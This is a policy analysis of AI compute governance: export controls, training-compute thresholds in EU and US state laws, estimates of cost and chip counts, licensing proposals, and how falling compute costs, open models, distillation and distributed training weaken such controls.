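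Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a ping in the same way in both cases. To enforce the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, BIS will also need to see data centres' customer records.

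## Laws and proposals based on training compute

Export controls apply when somebody sells a chip. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois instead impose duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute, whoever supplied the chips. This compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the three states.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers can count the total from their own records. Outsiders can estimate it for a language model if they know its number of weights and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

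6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is over the European threshold but under the American one.

Legislators can use training compute as a proxy for what a model will be able to do, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before there is a model to test. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, which was one of California's stated aims.

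### What the laws require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required developers to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report a cluster's location and computing power if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's figures, no AI data centre reached that size until September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the current laws requires owners to report a cluster as such.

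The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The European Commission (2025) can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

The three state laws use nearly identical definitions. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers have more duties.

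| Law | Main duties above the threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 |
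| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the European duties. The California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, as well as the original training. But it covers only developers who used that much compute themselves, so it doesn't apply to a small company that adapts somebody else's model. It also covers only models with broad training data and general uses, so it wouldn't apply to a specialised biology model, however much compute the model took.

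New York first planned to identify large developers by what they spent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the original test was $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models. It also covered smaller models that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

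The change matters for a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet, which could spend $1 billion on training and still have only the lighter duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes fines for unreported incidents and false statements only on large developers, so the start-up would risk little by ignoring even the lighter duties.

None of these laws limits how much compute a developer can use. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer cannot operate there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not need anyone's approval, so the requirement creates a register, like Pitt's in 1799. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the penalty for operating without a statement in Illinois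 at $1,000 a day. Over a year, that would be less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

### How many chips it takes

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice, training might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

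10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP with 29,000 H100s in 100 days, or with 58,000 in 50 days.

Nvidia advertises about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B200, a newer Blackwell chip. At the same 40%, a B200 does 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the job takes 1.3 million chip-days. The table assumes rents of $2 an hour for an H100 and $4 for a B200, though actual prices vary a good deal with contract length.

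| Threshold | Chip | Chips needed for 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | H100 | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | B200 | 1,300 | $12 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | B200 | 12,900 | $123 million |

These costs cover only the final training run, not staff or earlier failed experiments. They agree fairly well with the little that developers have disclosed. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $47 million at the H100 price. At these costs, New York's original spending test would have covered roughly the same developers as its compute threshold.

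### How many models are over the thresholds

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. Besides the best-known American companies, the developers included Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. Another 22 models might have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 appeared to exceed 10^26.

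The numbers are higher now, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The developers probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, all of which would also pass the revenue test.

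Fixed thresholds cover more models each year because developers keep using more compute to train them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest model's training compute would be only a tenth of the largest model's compute about 17 months later. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold. As training gets cheaper, more developers will also be able to afford runs that exceed the thresholds.

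In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. California, by contrast, requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions so that they still describe the frontier.

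Whether to raise a threshold depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as the field advances, or officials will spend their time on ordinary models. If they think models become dangerous at a certain level of capability, raising it would exempt models at least as dangerous as those that first worried them. California's instruction to follow the frontier favours the first purpose, although the legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks.

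### Who would notice a large training run

The state laws mostly depend on developers to classify themselves. California requires developers to publish a report with a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include training compute. Developers publish it when they release the model, months after training. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to document the compute they used and show this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request.

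Outsiders can check these claims only roughly. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model. An official with an estimate of 8 × 10^25 could not tell whether the model was over the American threshold.

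A training run on tens of thousands of chips involves many engineers, so employees would know about it, much as carters and servants knew about the Marprelate press. The Illinois law protects staff who handle critical safety risks if they report a violation.

Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring both AI developers and cloud providers to report training compute. A government could then compare the two reports, much as a magistrate in 1799 could compare a type founder's accounts with the register of printers. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. Heavy, steady traffic between the chips would suggest training, but the provider may not be able to tell what model the customer is training.

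Some leading developers rely mainly on rented computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's Colossus 1. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company could report on that training. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it.

Power use is a poor way to find a training run that only just crosses the American threshold. If each chip draws about 1,000 watts, the 29,000 H100s for such a run need 29 megawatts, or 35 to 44 megawatts with cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment, an average of about 159 megawatts each, so the run's chips would take up about a fifth of an average site's capacity. Over a year, a developer could do the same run with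 about 8,000 H100s and some 10 megawatts.

Satellite images and building permits are much better at showing who could train models with compute far above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

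New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If Anthropic used all of it for one training run, at the efficiency assumed above, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle but less power, and a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. That is still probably equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in two months.

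Many other sites are missing from these lists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and probably missed few of them, but a 40-megawatt site could easily be among those missing.

### Proposals for licences and caps

Several proposals would go beyond reporting and let governments limit large training runs. Sastry and colleagues describe some possible methods, though not every coauthor endorses them. Manufacturers could restrict the links between chips, so that a chip worked normally in a small group but could not join a huge training cluster. Or chips could require digital permission from several parties before starting a risky run, so that no single company or government could go ahead alone. Some of these ideas still need basic research, according to the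 paper.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap training compute and ban research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using current AI applications.

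AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, contains the most detailed plan. In this plan, called "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

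Like the 1637 decree, the scheme would cover almost everyone who handles the equipment, from the maker to the landlord. But it would also let both governments halt the chips in any data centre, a much stronger power than any searcher had over a press. Chip companies might oppose this, judging by Nvidia's "no kill switches" campaign.

Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030, since nobody can withdraw a model once it has been free to download. To stop a few companies from gaining too much power, the plan would instead require developers to publish their research and would give smaller countries a share of the world's compute. Alexander is less confident about this part, because a government could adopt the ban without the measures that spread power.

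### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of such limits often compare AI chips to uranium. Few plants can enrich uranium, a small amount is not enough for a bomb, and inspectors have experience tracking it. Chips also come from a few factories, and training a leading model takes large numbers of them.

The main objection is that nearly all uses of chips are harmless. Uranium has two important large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can account for the fuel at enrichment plants and reactors without knowing anything about the households that use the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because businesses and researchers use them for many purposes. One reader of Astral Codex Ten calls them "omni-use". A cluster that serves a chatbot today might train a new model next week, and an inspector has to look at the customer's work to tell which it is doing.

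Alexander replies that governments already regulate goods with mostly harmless uses. In the United States, factories and pharmacies that handle controlled medicines such as Xanax must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. He admits that these rules cause a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by a few percent.

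The comparison with medicines is better than the one with uranium, but it does not fully answer the privacy objection. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors can search. The equivalent for chips would record who rented computing power and perhaps what they did with it. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls and developing ways to check large workloads without exposing private data. If those methods worked, inspectors could learn the size of a training run without reading a customer's files. The loss of privacy would then fall mainly on the companies that run large clusters, which can bear it more easily than individuals can.

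Critics also doubt that regulators can separate AI chips from ordinary ones, since training a model and rendering video game graphics use similar mathematics. One reader predicts that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit until officials extended the rules to nearly every computer. Something like this began when Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 to comply with US export limits.

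For now, a training cluster is far more powerful than a home computer. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so 29,000 of them would cost nearly $1.2 billion. He says the largest successful training run on chips in scattered places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even though it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world.

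A rule for clusters avoids much of the difficulty of defining an AI chip, because officials can set the limit far above anything a household would own. Setting that limit would get harder if consumer chips improved enough. Plan A suggests that if output were on course to double, governments might cap the production of consumer chips or require designs that cannot train AI. Alexander expects that doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Either measure would restrict ordinary buyers, and it is unclear whether anyone can design a chip that is good for games but useless for training.

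### Calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

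In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Compute is not central to either proposal. The letter is about AI systems that do AI research, and Amodei's waiting period would depend on how much stronger a new model was, not how many operations it took to train. A company that broke the waiting period would be running a finished model, so a training threshold would not detect the violation.

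In practice, both would probably need some information about compute. A government cannot block a training run it does not know about, and companies' own reports are easier to trust if cloud providers' records support them. An international agreement would depend on compute even more, because the United States and China would each want evidence that the other was keeping to the agreed pace, and large clusters are easier to count than research projects.

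David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Established companies can gain from rules that burden newcomers, as the patentees who petitioned for the 1586 decree did. But the waiting period would also hold back Anthropic and give rivals with weaker models time to catch up.

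## What falling compute costs do to controls

Governments set export limits and compute thresholds as fixed numbers, but each year a dollar buys more compute and developers get more out of the same amount. English press laws did not have this problem, because equipping a small printing house cost about as much in the 1720s as in the 1620s.

### Three trends

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It divided the total arithmetic performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Nearly all of the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

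Chinese companies that bought only what Nvidia could legally sell them missed this improvement. In the third quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on the H20 bought about a seventh as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, and half as much as a dollar spent on an A100 in early 2023. These figures understate the H20's value for running models because they ignore its fast memory.

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, is much harder to measure. It improves when developers find better algorithms or better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. A widely used 2024 estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64. The article's author, who worked on that estimate, now guesses a factor of 10 each year when later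 stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The ranges are wide because few developers disclose their training compute, and comparing two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold.

Meanwhile, developers are spending more on their largest training runs. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Since chip price trends let each dollar buy 1.49 times as much compute each year, that spending would buy about 5.2 times as much compute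 each year, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute for the largest language models.

### What a $100 million capability costs later

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute to train a model with some new capability. If a dollar buys *h* times as much compute each year, and the compute needed falls *a*-fold each year, then the cost of training another model with that capability after *t* years is:

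$100 million ÷ (*h* × *a*)^*t*

With an older estimate of 1.35 for *h*, and 3 for *a*, the cost of the capability falls about fourfold a year, to about $25 million after one year and $1.5 million after three.

Some past cases fit this fairly well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

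Chips have recently improved faster than 1.35-fold a year, and all four rows of the table below use Epoch AI's current figure of 1.49-fold. Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency now range much more widely. The lowest in the table, 1.57-fold a year, comes from small experiments in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The highest, about 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute. MIRI fitted lines through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute, then weighted the results by judgement.

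| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | $43 million | $7.8 million |
| 3-fold | $22 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold | $6.7 million | $30,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.1 million | $140 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the projected cost far more than uncertainty about chip prices. With the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, the two ends of Epoch AI's range for chip prices give costs of $0.8 million and $1.5 million after three years.

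The bottom row can't be right over three years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and $140 would now rent one H100 for about three days, far too little to train a model as good as GPT-4. MIRI's rate probably better describes how quickly other developers can copy a new model in its first months than a trend that lasts for years.

If spending on the largest training run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $100 million to $4.3 billion over the same three years. Reaching an old capability is therefore getting cheaper while reaching a new one is getting more expensive.

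### Savings that depend on scale

The formula assumes that developers save the same proportion of compute whatever the size of their models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper investigated which inventions were responsible.

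The researchers first took a small modern model, replaced its newer methods with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer methods cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.9.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. If this trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, the Transformer alone reduces the compute needed by about 350-fold. Adding the other improvements, they could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold. At very small scales, they think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they would expect from better hardware.

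Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that halves the compute needed for a tiny model but cuts it a thousandfold for a huge one. A university laboratory that tested it on a tiny model might not notice how good it was.

This complicates the $100 million example, because a developer who trains a model today already uses a Transformer, so someone who copies the model next year will save nothing by switching to one. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. If most past progress depended on the starting point in this way, the cost of matching today's models could fall much more slowly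 than threefold a year until someone finds a new design.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to the scale of leading models. The experiments also didn't test better data or later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason.

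Better data may explain much of the rest. Experiments that Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026 combined public model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from each of those years. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better designs cut it only 3.7-fold. These models were also small, and the experimenters think large models may benefit less from careful data selection.

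The compute needed to reach a given level of capability seems to fall quickly in practice, whatever the reason. In Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, a version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much compute.

Whether savings depend on scale matters a great deal to a government that restricts chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, and describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough training compute to use it. In that case, a developer short of chips could read every published paper and still fall behind. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow the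 discovery of better algorithms.

### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spender, gets better performance for the same money.

They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with capability X. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches X first, followed by the smaller company. Eventually the individual can afford X too, but by then the large company has reached capabilities that nobody else has.

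The trends above allow a rough estimate of the delay. If the cost of matching a given model falls about 4.5-fold a year, a laboratory that can spend only $1 million on a training run can match a $100 million model after about three years. If the leading developer spends $350 million the following year, the laboratory will need nearly four years to match that model. Each further year of growth at this rate in the leading developer's spending adds about ten months to the wait.

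The largest spenders may also keep some of the savings to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Google designs its own chips and gets them at close to production cost.

On some tasks, the leader's advantage eventually disappears. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. The same could happen with a dangerous capability, because someone whose model is good enough to help them make a pathogen doesn't need a better one.

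Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could still use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. Because dangerous capabilities will usually appear first among the largest spenders, they conclude that governments should watch those developers most closely and use the time before others catch up to prepare.

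The paper's basic model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. The paper later drops this assumption, which is the one that matters most for controls because people can also use published or stolen weights.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the model scored 94.1 on a combined scale, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

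DeepSeek got that figure by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of H800 time it used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went on the main training run, which took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. About 119,000 hours went on extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 on the final stage of training.

The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff and priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. If an H800 cost the same, the 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, excluding servers and a building. That is eleven times the reported training cost, though DeepSeek could reuse the chips, so it would be wrong to charge the full amount to one model.

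The $5.6 million also did not cover R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Much of the excitement about the company's low costs was about R1.

Even so, the saving in compute was real. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

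6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which came out five months earlier and scored lower on SemiAnalysis's scale.

Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3's low training cost was roughly to be expected. By his account, training costs were falling about fourfold a year and the model was somewhat weaker than the best American ones, so it would normally have cost about an eighth as much to train as the best American models of a year earlier. Amodei runs a competitor and so had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his fourfold rate is close to the one in the older version of the $100 million example.

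The headline figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's compute leaves out the experiments that preceded the final training run. It was a fair estimate of the compute bill for a second developer that had chips and a copy of DeepSeek's recipe, but much too low for a company starting with nothing. Chip controls raise the cost of both the experiments and the final run.

### How far behind open models are

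Most people who want a capability don't need to train a model, because they can wait for an open-weight model that has it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It had earlier estimated three months.

Other measures give similar results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

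These figures may make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, with nine public ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Some developers had probably trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. In that comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it may have narrowed again since. *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot's earlier K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

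Security officials care most about how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get something similar without safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that this time had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

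All of these lags are far shorter than the three years the $1 million laboratory would have to wait. One reason is that the companies behind the best open models are much richer than that laboratory. They also need less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capability index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much compute, though that estimate is more speculative.

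At the efficiency assumed earlier for training on H100s, Moonshot's run would take about 166,000 chip-days and cost $8 million in rent. The run falls below every compute threshold now in law. Under the American rule of November 2026, a Chinese company can still rent just under 760 H200s abroad without a licence, enough to finish the run in a little over seven months. The company would need more chips for its experiments, but the example shows that a limit on large clusters does little to stop a developer who is content to be slightly behind.

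Capable models take a little longer to reach home computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months before. More recent scores are consistent with that. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. A model of that size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes when its weights are compressed to four bits each, so it fits on the best gaming card of 2025, which had 32 gigabytes. Compression makes a model slightly worse, so the true lag is probably a little longer than ten months.

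No export control on data-centre chips can stop someone from running such a model on a card they already own.

### Learning from a better model's answers

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, researchers distilled a model called BERT into DistilBERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities, had 40% fewer weights and took 3% as much compute to train.

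In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to answer well. Estimates of training compute usually count only what the second developer used, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency.

Distillation is a problem for chip controls because the stronger model runs on its owner's chips. A Chinese developer that trains its model on answers bought from an American company benefits from American compute without importing or renting chips. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but a developer can spread its questions over many accounts or buy answers through resellers, and each question looks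 much like an ordinary customer's.

But a developer can rely on distillation only after someone else has trained a better model. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but doesn't let a developer with the same amount of compute go beyond it. Distillation therefore strengthens the access effect but does little for a company that wants to lead. It also can't explain all of China's progress, since Chinese companies have developed some original methods.

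### Training in several places

Controls on training clusters assume that the chips have to be close together, because in ordinary training they exchange results after every step. Suppose two data centres are training a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. A full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the computation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle for more than half the time.

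DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends the overall change to the other sites. The sites combine the changes and start the next round from the same updated model. If the two data centres did this every 500 steps, they would spend 16 seconds on each exchange, about once every 83 minutes.

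Each site still has to hold the whole model and the data needed to update it. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, that comes to 1.6 terabytes for this example, so every site would need at least 20 H100s just to hold it all in memory.

The largest companies already train models across several sites, as Google did with the first Gemini Ultra in 2023. Training across sites does little to weaken controls, because a company that links several huge buildings is no harder to find than one that uses a single building, and American rules on renting chips already count linked data centres as one.

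Training on scattered chips would be a bigger problem for inspectors. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Later distributed training runs have been larger but are still far smaller than those for leading models. If the methods improve a great deal, a smuggler with a few dozen chips in each of a hundred offices could train a model that now requires a visible cluster, and inspectors who looked only for large sites would miss it. For now, anyone with that many chips would train a better model by putting them in one building.

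### Why large amounts of compute still matter

Some of the savings in training require more compute afterwards. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this has about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in compute for the main training stage, but each answer takes more compute to produce. Models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, use even more.

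Running a model at a given level of performance is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about three. But it also found that much of the progress on these benchmarks depended on using more expensive models.

Demand has grown faster than prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the H100 rental prices assumed earlier, the quarter's spending would pay for about seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so most of the money must go to experiments, serving customers and much larger runs.

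A country with few chips may have an excellent model and still be unable to run many copies of it. This matters much more to a government that wants AI in every office, or an army that wants thousands of agents working at once, than to a criminal who needs one copy for a week.

Memory makes this shortage worse. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory and store the text it is working on for every user. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight H100s can hold and about twenty times the memory of the best gaming card. Anyone can download the model, but few people own a machine that can run it at a useful speed.

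High-bandwidth memory is scarce even for lawful buyers, and algorithms that need less arithmetic don't always need less memory. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by using few of its weights at a time, but its owner still has to store all of them. Restrictions on memory could therefore remain effective after restrictions on processing speed have lost much of their effect.

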